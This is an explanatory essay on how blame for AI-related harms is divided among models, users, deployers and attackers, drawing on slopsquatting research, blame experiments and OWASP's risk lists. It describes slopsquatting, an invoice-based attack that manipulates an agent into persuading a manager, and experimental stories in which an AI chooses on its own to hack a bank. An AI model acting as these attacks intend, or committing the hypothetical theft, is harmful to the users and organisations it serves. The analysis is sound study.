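# Whether an AI failure is blamed on the model or on the person who relied on it

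## What does it mean to blame the model or the person who relied on it?

Many harms involving artificial intelligence occur only when an AI system produces something wrong and a person or organisation acts on it. For example, a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, or a diagnostic tool misreads a scan and a doctor follows it. Accounts of such harms tend to name only one of the two events as the failure. The same facts may be described as a hallucination, which directs attention to the model and the company that built it, or as overreliance, which directs attention to the person who should have checked.

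Security frameworks, incident databases, evaluations and courts all have to choose in some form between blaming the model and blaming the person who relied on it, and that choice affects which safeguards people build. An ordinary programming example is enough to explain the terms.

### A package that did not exist

Programmers install much of their software as packages, which are bundles of code that others have published. A single command downloads a package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding assistant how to extract tables from PDF invoices. The assistant replies with plausible code and a command to install a package. No genuine project has that package's name, which the model assembled from parts of real ones. But an attacker has noticed that models tend to produce this name and has registered a malicious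 package under it. When the programmer runs the command, the malicious code copies the shop's customer records.

The shop is imaginary, but the attack is real, and security researchers call it slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and all five models invented the same 104 names. Attackers have so far exploited few of these names. In about six months, 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered, and at least one of those registrations carried malware. Most programmers who accept an invented name therefore get an error message and lose a few minutes. The shop was unlucky, but its case is plausible, since at least 23 of the names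 the models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

Four parties recur in cases like this one. The developer is the organisation that builds or trains the AI system, although in everyday software talk the word means a programmer. The deployer puts the system into use and sets its permissions, interface and checks. Here the deployer is the shop, which gave its staff the assistant and let them install packages without approval. The user, here the programmer, reads the system's output or delegates a task to it. The customers are the injured third party and had no dealings with the assistant. A choice between "the model" and "the user" leaves out the shop's decisions.

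### Cause, blame, payment and prevention

"Whose failure was it?" combines four questions: what caused the harm, who deserves blame, who must pay, and who can best prevent a repeat. In the package case, the leak had at least five causes, the attacker deserves most of the blame, the shop may well have to pay, and the registry could most easily stop the next attack.

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without a given factor. If not, that factor is a but-for cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The leak would not have happened if the system had not invented the name, because the programmer would have installed a genuine package or written the code by hand. It also would not have happened if the programmer had not accepted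 the name, which would have remained a line of text on a screen. The leak is therefore a jointly caused harm, one that needed both the system's error and someone's reliance on it. But the attacker's upload, the registry's practice of accepting first uploads without review and, probably, the shop's decision to do without an approval step are but-for causes too. The test does not rank these causes. Anyone who calls one of them "the" cause is engaged in cause selection and needs some further ground for the choice.

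The but-for test also has a known gap when either of two causes would have been enough, as can happen when models share an error. Suppose the programmer had asked two assistants from different companies, both had given one of those 104 names, and either answer would have been enough. Without one answer, the other would still have led to the installation, so neither is a but-for cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader condition, which both answers meet: a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Porter and colleagues also ask only whether an actor was *a* cause, which sets aside the dispute over which cause mattered most.

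Blame requires more than causation. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause harm but cannot be morally responsible for it, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a person. If they are right, someone who blames the model is either saying that it caused the harm or blaming an organisation behind it, usually the developer.

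The attacker meant to do harm and so bears the largest share of the blame. The programmer's share depends on what she knew about invented names, how much time she had and what the shop had told her. She may be blamed more than that because she is the one identifiable person who typed the command. *What's my role?* (2024) calls such a person a "liability sink", an operator who absorbs blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. Experiments are needed to find out whom people actually blame.

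The customers are unlikely to find the attacker, so he will probably pay nothing, and they will look for a defendant they can identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several wrongful acts were each necessary for a harm, the law commonly holds each wrongdoer liable for all of it. A later negligent act does not relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, though a later intentional act can. So the programmer's carelessness would not release the developer from a claim, but the attacker's crime might. Even that is arguable, because the rule concerns people who intervene after the defendant has acted, and the attacker registered the name after the developer released the model but before the assistant recommended the package.

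The shop's liability depends on how far courts treat an AI system's conduct as the conduct of whoever deploys it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that the law should treat it that way. They cite a German court that in June 2026 held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. That ruling concerned statements to the public, whereas the shop's assistant advises the shop's own staff. If courts extended the reasoning to such advice, the shop would owe its customers compensation even if nobody there had behaved badly.

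The registries are in a strong position to prevent a repeat, although few people would think to blame them. A registry that blocks a name that models are known to invent protects every user of every model. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, but its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names he had disclosed were still open to registration. Model developers can intervene earlier. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes eliminating invented names by monitoring package names while the model is still writing. If only one developer did this, other companies' models would still produce the same names. The shop could require approval before the install command runs. The programmer can only check each package individually, and has to get every check right.

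The job may also belong to nobody. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd says in TechTarget's *Slopsquatting explained* that the risk is not yet on the audit checklists or insurance questionnaires of most organisations he talks to, "because it doesn't fit an existing category". Porter and colleagues would call this a gap in role-responsibility, their term for the tasks and duties that come with a position. Such a gap can exist before any harm occurs or anyone deserves blame.

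### Hallucination, reliance and overreliance

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or invented; some sources prefer the word confabulation. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, define it as a property of the output. They note that the term is contested, partly because some philosophers think such systems are indifferent to truth rather than mistaken in their perceptions. More importantly for blame, they observe that taxonomies of hallucination classify text by comparing it with a reference. An error that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as one that a reader acts on, although the second may be the only one that does harm.

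Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, or letting the system act, without doing the work oneself. Unlike trust, it is a behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that people may rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, is one possible explanation for relying too much. The paper also lists causes outside the user's mind, including interfaces that do nothing to slow the user down, models that cannot express uncertainty reliably, and organisations that treat a system as an authority. The fact that a programmer accepted a bad package is therefore not enough to show automation bias, because one of these other causes could explain it.

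Overreliance is harder to define. Under a common research definition, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts, people over-rely when they accept incorrect AI advice, as the programmer clearly did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as overreliance only if the person's initial decision was correct and they then switched to the AI's wrong advice. The programmer had no package in mind before she asked, so her case does not count under this definition. The narrower definition suits an experiment in which participants answer once before seeing the AI's advice and once after, but it fits poorly with work in which people consult the assistant because they have no answer of their own.

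*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues against defining appropriate reliance by its outcome. Suppose a person gets a task right 60% of the time and an AI system gets it right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain, they should follow the system. Yet when the system errs, an outcome-based definition classes following it as overreliance. Or suppose the system gives identical advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower defaults while the other repays. Under the same definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. The paper instead proposes calling reliance appropriate when the system's expected performance is better than the person's.

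That alternative removes the hindsight, but it does not settle the package case. About 95 in 100 of the packages the assistant names are real, and few programmers could do as well from memory, so the programmer was right to rely on the assistant rather than on her memory. But she could also have spent two minutes looking the package up, and the question is whether she should have. The most useful definition of overreliance is therefore accepting an output or action that is wrong *and that a reasonable check would have caught*. The definition needs the word "reasonable", and people can disagree about which checks are reasonable.

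The usual advice is to confirm that a package exists before installing it. But once an attacker has registered a name that a model invented, the package does exist, so the check passes when it is needed. The check can also pass for a harmless package that is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDFs. PyPI has a package of that name, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012; the PDF tool is called "tabula-py". Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for invented names and found that half of the names it flagged already belonged to registered packages, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

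A more demanding check can work. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a near miss at the software firm Softjourn, which requires staff to inspect by hand any package that an AI recommends. An engineer opened the source, saw a project a few days old with almost no downloads, and stopped. The story is second-hand, but the check is plausible. It would not catch everything, though. The Hacker News (2026) reported on nearly 800 malicious npm packages, which may or may not have used AI-invented names. They contained a large file of ordinary-looking analytics code, apparently meant to mislead anyone reviewing the package quickly.

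So a programmer who confirmed that the package existed and then installed it over-relied if the reasonable check was the one at Softjourn, but not if it was the usual advice. Somebody has to choose that standard, and anyone who lists "user overreliance" in a report as a finding of fact has already chosen one. Dropping the standard and counting every accepted error as overreliance is not neutral either, because it treats every jointly caused harm as the user's failure, including harms that no feasible check would have prevented.

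### A formula for expected harm

Some of the argument can proceed without the labels. For a single output,

expected harm = chance that the output is wrong × chance that someone acts on it when it is wrong × cost of doing so.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them are wrong, and users accept 60% of the wrong ones, which leads to 30 harmful acts. Halving either the error rate or the acceptance rate would reduce that to 15, so these figures are no reason to call either rate the real problem. A sensible choice between them would depend on which is easier to reduce. In practice the two rates are not independent, since people who seldom see an error may stop looking for one.

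If nobody acts on a wrong answer, no harm comes from relying on it, however bad the answer is. A participant in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) described a chatbot's advice to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs if someone had followed it. The cost term is an average, which for invented packages combines many failed installations that do almost no harm with a very few thefts that do a lot.

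When an AI agent acts without review, the chance that a wrong output leads to action is 1. In the example, all 50 errors become harmful acts, and the error rate would have to fall from 5% to 3% to bring the number back to 30. Agents already act on wrong package names in this way. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido registered "react-codeshift", a name that a model had apparently blended from two real packages, before an attacker could. The name had spread through a set of AI-written instructions for coding agents, and agents were trying to run the package themselves. The user may never have seen the name, so it would be odd to say they accepted bad advice. Whoever let the agents install packages without review had already set the acceptance rate at 1. That decision is part of the deployment configuration, which covers what the system may do between points of human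 involvement and what people can see, stop and undo.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a similar formula for agents that take many steps. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps before review is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at 1%, that is 9.6% for ten steps and 18.2% for twenty. Doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the chance, although the paper describes the growth as faster than linear. The paper also reduces the severity of a harm by the chance that someone detects it in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If those chances are 80% and 50%, the expected loss falls by 40%. For the shop's customers, the reduction would be close to zero because nobody can undo the copying of a record.

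## Whom do people blame when a person and an AI both contributed?

Jurors, journalists and people who write incident reports all practise cause selection when they single out the model or the programmer as the cause of a leak like the shop's. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews experiments without any AI that identified several influences on this choice. In a chain of events, people tend to pick the cause closest to the outcome. They also tend to pick whoever broke a norm, and this can outweigh closeness. If the earlier person broke a rule and the later one did not, acting last makes almost no difference. People also see actions that someone intended, or whose results they could foresee, as more causal than accidents or physical events. In the shop's case, closeness counts against the programmer because she acted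 after the model answered. Neither she nor the model intended the theft, and whether she broke a norm depends on what checks the shop expected.

### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with online participants from the UK and the US. Each participant read a short story about a theft from a fictional bank, then rated every party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. The scales were separate, so a high score for one party did not force a low score for another. The table gives the mean causality ratings.

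| Study | What happens in the story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for money; AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| 2 | User orders the hack; AI carries it out | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| 2 | User asks for money; AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| 3 | AI orders the hack; human carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
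| 3 | AI asks for money; human chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| 4 | User orders the hack; developer ignored its test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | User asks for money; developer tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | User orders the hack; AI has two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (tool) | |
| 5 | User asks for money; AI has two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | |

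Study 1 gave 50 participants a story in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than Brown (78.4 against 45) and thought it better able to foresee the result (67.9 against 38.1). They rated the likelihood of the theft at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown, so many apparently did not see Brown's request as strictly necessary, although it triggered the breach in the story. The AI acted last, broke the law and chose the crime, and any of these could explain why participants blamed it more. In their written reasons, participants mentioned intention and foreseeability most often (26% of responses), then autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

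Study 2 separated some of these explanations by varying how much the AI decided, with about 160 participants in three groups. When Brown told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank, participants blamed him more than the AI (86.7 against 47.4), reversing the earlier order. The AI was still closest to the theft, so closeness cannot explain the reversal. Brown's new criminal intent can explain why his own score rose, but it does not easily explain why blame for the AI fell from 73.7 to 47.4 for the same hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw an AI that follows orders as having little autonomy. But when the AI chose the goal as well as the method, after Brown had only mentioned his political ambitions, the ratings hardly differed from those when it chose the method alone.

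Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Its 160 participants rated Brown as more causal whether or not the AI had ordered the crime. A human who chose to hack received a blame rating of 93.9, while an AI in the same position that made the same choice received 73.8. Even the harmless request for money was rated 49.7 when a human made it and 25.9 when an AI did. So participants blamed an autonomous AI heavily, but less than they blamed a person who did the same thing.

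Study 4 added the developer, again with about 160 participants. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the AI chose the crime, and the developer had not tested the AI enough. Brown left the AI running while grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously. This second version comes closest to overreliance in the series. Participants still put little blame on Brown (36.4, against 68.5 for the AI and 82.2 for the developer).

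In the Study 2 story without a developer, Brown's blame rating had been 49.7. Ratings of the AI did not change significantly, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that a developer's presence reduces what people attribute to the user but not to the AI. The evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. The drops in Brown's causality and blame scores were only just statistically significant, and a direct test did not find that his ratings fell significantly more than the AI's. Those two scores did not fall when he had ordered the crime himself. The two studies also recruited separate samples, and the participants in Study 4 were on average almost nine years older.

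Study 5 split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, the 80 participants rated the tool as significantly more causal than the language model, which fits the usual preference for the closest cause. The paper reports that the rating for the AI as a whole also fell, from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone, and the two parts average 73.5. Brown's rating fell further, from 50.9 to 25, although he had made the same request. Comparing samples again calls for caution, but this suggests that describing the machinery in detail makes the user seem less important. An incident report that lists a model, a search tool and a software agent might therefore lead readers to judge the user less harshly than one that mentions only "the AI".

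All five experiments concern one invented theft, with the facts settled in advance and nothing at stake for the participants. A bigger limitation for hallucination and overreliance is that the theft is a deliberate crime, and when the AI chooses it, Brown never reads, believes or approves anything the AI produces. The programmer, by contrast, read the model's answer and acted on it. In Study 3 the human is last in the chain and scored higher both times, but he knew he was robbing a bank.

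### Mistakes instead of crimes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the machine less. In Franklin, Awad and Lagnado's *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 participants blamed machine drivers more than human ones, but each participant judged only one kind of driver. These findings could both hold if people judge a machine more harshly than a person when each drives alone, but blame the machine less when a person shares control and can also be blamed.

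*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for office work, from four experiments with about 1,800 participants in total. In the scenario, an audit finds that a two-member team at a bank has mishandled loan applications, and nothing indicates which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a sliding scale. For a simple filing error, they gave a human employee 65 points out of 100 when the other member was an AI, and 53.8 when it was another person. The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. It ranged from 7 points in the first experiment to 14 when the misconduct was falsifying clients' finances.

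Nyilasy and colleagues also point to autonomy as an explanation. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose, which accounted for a little under half of the effect. This can be reconciled with the bank robbery study, because Carro and Lagnado stated outright that the AI had made the decision, and participants blamed it. Without such a statement, people seem to assume that the human was in charge.

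A rival explanation is that people blame an AI when they see a mind in it. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found this in three studies, two of which manipulated how human-like the AI's mind seemed. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this explanation too and found it did not explain their effect.

Carro and Lagnado cite two experiments whose results are hard to compare because only the first asked about blame. In the first, by Qiao and colleagues, people judged humans and AI systems in mental health care about equally for causality and blame. In the second, by Brailsford and colleagues, people tended to hold the AI more responsible in everyday collaboration. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), participants held an active AI driving assistant much more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, while their ratings of the human driver hardly changed. Nationality may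 also matter. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), which covered the US, the UK, China and Singapore, reports that UK participants blamed people more for producing harmful content with a language model than without one.

The closest case to someone trusting a wrong AI answer is a scenario in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. In the scenario, a man with kidney problems is harmed after following an AI-generated weight-loss plan that a friend passed on. When participants divided the fault among the victim, the friend and the company that deployed the AI, they gave the victim 64.3% on average. Earlier, when they could also blame the AI itself, fewer than one in ten did, compared with 37% in another scenario where an AI deleted business data. People may be readier to blame an AI that acts than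 one that advises, but the diet scenario also gave participants more reason to blame the victim, because the AI had recommended seeing a doctor and the researchers gave the company no causal role in the harm.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied real accidents and the news coverage that followed them. She uses the term for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

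One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators thought too much water was flowing, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument showed them the water level directly, and they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

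Elish also explains how rules can produce this result. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a hospital where a chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not take, and the nurse, whose job has become catching such errors, is blamed.

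The operators in Elish's cases did make mistakes, so the claim must be that they took more than their share of the blame. Porter and colleagues judge whether blame is fair by asking whether the operator could practically have acted differently and understood the situation well enough. How often people who don't meet those conditions are blamed anyway is a separate question, and a few famous accidents cannot settle it. Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer.

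Carro and Lagnado found that the more autonomous AI drew more blame and the user with little control drew less, which appears to conflict with Elish. Differences in the user's role and in what readers knew may explain this. In most of Carro and Lagnado's stories, Brown only gives an instruction, whereas Elish's operators watch over a machine and are the last people able to intervene. Brown does have a duty to supervise in the version with the shopping trip, and he was still blamed least. However, readers of that version also learned that better testing by the developer could have anticipated the failure. The public had similar information after the Therac-25 inquiries, but not a week after Three Mile Island.

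Experiments in which a person supervises the machine support Elish. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the machine less when both it and the human driver had failed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) provides more direct evidence. Its participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. So the crumple zone seems to exist for people who supervise a system, at least when little is known about what the companies did. It probably extends to people who act on a system's output, such as the programmer with her package. It does not apply when an AI commits an obvious wrong on its own initiative. Jurors hear far more evidence than newspaper readers do, and the jury in one case against Tesla divided the fault between the driver and the company.

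People who blame the AI may still end up blaming the user or the victim, because the law does not accept an AI as a party at fault. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. Three participants who read about a leaked manuscript each began by giving 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, one of them moved its whole share to the company. Another divided it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

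In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, part of its share of the blame shifted to the victim or the user. In 27% of them, one or both received more than a proportional split would have given them. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI available both times, so an unknown part of the shift may come from people changing their minds.

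## Why do security frameworks name the same failure differently?

Security teams face a version of the jurors' choice when they list risks, because they have to name each one. The best-known list for large language models (LLMs) comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline, according to Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents. The list therefore influences which risks get a safeguard, a test or a line in an audit.

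OWASP has one entry for harms like the shop's, in which someone acts on a model's false output. It first named the entry after the person's part in the harm and later renamed it after the model's part.

### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

OWASP's *LLM09*, the ninth entry in the 2023 edition, was titled "Overreliance" and concerned people or systems that trust a model's false output without checking it. The 2025 edition, dated November 2024, kept the entry in ninth place but renamed it. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes the core weakness as false or misleading output that looks credible, and overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the damage worse.

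OWASP's two definitions are more alike than their titles. The "Overreliance" entry began with a model that produces an error and presents it with authority, and the "Misinformation" entry still mentioned users who fail to verify what they read. Both describe harm caused jointly by the model and the user, but OWASP named the first entry after the user's part and the second after the model's. The 2025 wording understates reliance by saying that it makes the damage worse, since there is usually no damage without it.

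OWASP also changed its example about an invented package. In the 2023 version, a model suggests a package that does not exist, and a programmer, "trusting the AI", installs a malicious one. The example doesn't mention who uploaded the malicious package, and OWASP concludes that programmers should cross-check what a model suggests. The 2025 version begins with attackers looking for package names that coding assistants often invent. The programmers still rely on the assistant, but they appear halfway through, and OWASP draws no lesson for them.

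In the other 2025 scenario, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. The chatbot's bad advice harms patients, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP attributes this to insufficient oversight and reliability, and does not ask whether the patients should have sought a second opinion. One of OWASP's real examples is Air Canada, which lost a case over its chatbot's advice. The new scenarios therefore moved blame from the user to attackers and deployers, more than to the companies that build the models.

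The preventive measures changed less. OWASP listed eight in each edition, and the table pairs them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. In retrieval, the system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

| 2023, "Overreliance" | 2025, "Misinformation" |
|---|---|
| 1. Monitor and review outputs; compare several answers to one prompt | No separate measure, though measure 3 includes human oversight |
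| 2. Cross-check outputs with trusted outside sources | 3. Encourage users to cross-check; have trained reviewers check critical information |
| 3. Improve the model, for example by fine-tuning | 2. Improve the model, for example by fine-tuning |
| 4. Check outputs automatically against known facts | 4. Validate key outputs automatically, especially where the stakes are high |
| 5. Split complex tasks among several agents | Dropped |
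| 6. Tell users about risks and limitations | 5. Tell users about risks and limitations |
| 7. Design interfaces with filters, warnings and labels | 7. Design interfaces with filters and labels; state the intended field of use |
| 8. Set secure coding practices | 6. Set secure coding practices |
| No equivalent | 1. Use retrieval from trusted databases |
| No equivalent | 8. Train users in the model's limitations, verification and critical thinking |

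OWASP kept six of the eight measures when it changed the name. It dropped comparing several answers and splitting tasks, both of which improve the output without any effort from the user. It added retrieval, which also improves the output, and user training. Users therefore have slightly more to do under the new list, named after the model's error, than under the old one, named after their overreliance.

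A small change in wording also moved the job of checking output to the user. In 2023 OWASP told whoever runs the system to cross-check its output, but in 2025 it told them to "encourage users" to do so.

Measures to improve the model's answers did move to the top of the list. The 2023 list opened with monitoring and cross-checking, whereas the 2025 list opens with retrieval and fine-tuning. A team with time for only the first two measures might have checked answers in 2023 and improved them in 2025. But OWASP does not present either list as a ranking, so the order is weak evidence of what it thought most important.

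### Votes and incidents in the 2026 edition

OWASP published the next edition in August 2026 and moved the entry from ninth place to seventh. It kept the title "Misinformation" but widened the definition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the entry now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Respan explains the risk as something downstream trusting a wrong output, which makes reliance central to the entry again, though software as well as people can now be what relies on the output.

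Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, describes the 2025 entry as mostly about users who trust fluent output too much. That description fits the 2023 entry better, since OWASP had already made overreliance secondary in 2025. The 2026 edition added agents. Two of the measures Infosecurity Magazine lists suit this change because neither requires a user to check anything. One is to base outputs on authoritative, current sources, and the other is to have the model verify claims before it acts.

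OWASP had previously based its ranking on practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, it combined their votes with a record of incidents. OWASP's Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that it made the change because there was enough data for the first time.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) explain how the project collected and classified incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead the Top 10 project, although their analysis is not an official OWASP document. The project gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Of those, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a collection of AI harms and controversies that reads mostly like news reports. Language models sorted the incidents into 20 candidate risks, and a statistical model then corrected the counts for the sorting errors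 it could estimate.

To combine the two sources, Lambros and Wilson put votes and incident rates on a common scale, which measures how far each risk lies above or below the average. They then calculated

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score.

With these weights, a risk that voters place one unit below average must be three units above average in the incident data to get an average overall score. ReversingLabs reports that the project's leaders gave votes the larger weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data should not overturn. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, but according to Lambros and Wilson only about 29 people scored the risks, so the consensus is narrower than the number of contributors suggests.

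The two sources disagreed most about misinformation. Voters ranked it 13th of 20 risks, with a plausible range of 9th to 16th, while it ranked 2nd in the incidents, with a range of 1st to 5th. Lambros and Wilson estimate a 99% probability that the two sources disagree about it.

A risk that voters ranked 13th made the top ten because the published list has the same ten entries as in 2025, some with new names or a wider scope. The working group left out six new candidates, including the poisoning of an AI system's long-term memory, which voters had ranked 4th.

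The rise from ninth to seventh is also less significant than it looks. Lambros and Wilson repeated the combination 16,000 times to allow for uncertainty, and misinformation reached the top five in fewer than one run in twenty. They could not reliably separate it from the three risks that OWASP published below it, so they decline to rank those four.

### Why the incidents ranked misinformation so high

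OWASP explains that model output now drives decisions and software tools, so "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". In the passage Invicti quotes, OWASP adds that the incident record shows this happening more often than voters assume. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, which wastes three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with permission to change live systems could do far more damage before anyone checked.

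The reasoning is plausible, since agents that tried to install the invented package "react-codeshift" turned a wrong answer into an attempted action without anyone's approval. But the incident ranking is poor evidence for it. Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high position partly to the many deepfakes and pieces of AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC. In such cases, someone usually makes false content on purpose and the public is deceived. These cases don't involve a person relying on an assistant's mistake or a wrong answer causing a wrong action.

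The categories also overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, as deliberate misuse of AI or as a way round a safety filter, and Lambros and Wilson found that human reviewers struggled to choose between these labels. They measured the accuracy of the sorting only on the vulnerability databases, where it ranged from 93% for the best categories to 13% for the worst, and had to assume a figure for AIAAIC. A single reviewer, the project's author, produced the 1,200 labels used as the answer key and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. Lambros and Wilson expect better data to move misinformation more than any other entry.

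OWASP's change of title from "Overreliance" to "Misinformation" may have contributed to the result. In everyday use, "misinformation" means false content that circulates in public, so a classifier is likely to put deepfakes under that label, while few would fit under "Overreliance". If so, the incident ranking partly reflects the choice of name, but this is a guess because nobody has sorted the incidents again under the old title.

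The incident data has the opposite bias, because about 95% of the classified incidents come from vulnerability databases. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) points out that an entry in CVE, one of the three databases, records a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. RockCyber makes this point about prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads changes its behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Voters ranked prompt injection 1st, but it ranked 12th in the incident data.

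Similarly, when a lawyer cites a case that an AI invented, there is no faulty version for a vendor to fix, and the incident would probably reach OWASP's collection only through AIAAIC, if it did at all. The data may therefore include too many deepfakes and too few cases of mistaken reliance, and second place is weak evidence of how often people act on wrong answers.

Across all the risks they could compare, Lambros and Wilson found an agreement score of 0.20 between the rankings by votes and by incidents, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings may agree moderately or no better than chance. RockCyber interprets the low score as information "about our categories, not about our experts". That seems right for misinformation, because an incident rate isn't meaningful for a category that includes both lawyers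 citing invented precedents and propagandists making fake videos.

### Trust as the thing attacked

OWASP has a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. The agentic list's ninth entry, ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers attackers or badly designed agents that use people's trust to steer their decisions or obtain sensitive information.

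Suppose an attacker plants false bank details in an invoice. A company's AI finance assistant reads the invoice and recommends urgent payment, giving a convincing explanation, and a manager approves the transfer. The company's log shows that the manager authorised the payment but may not show how the assistant persuaded her. An investigator who reads only the log will conclude that she was careless. Elish's moral crumple zone arises here because the attacker wanted a human to take the last step.

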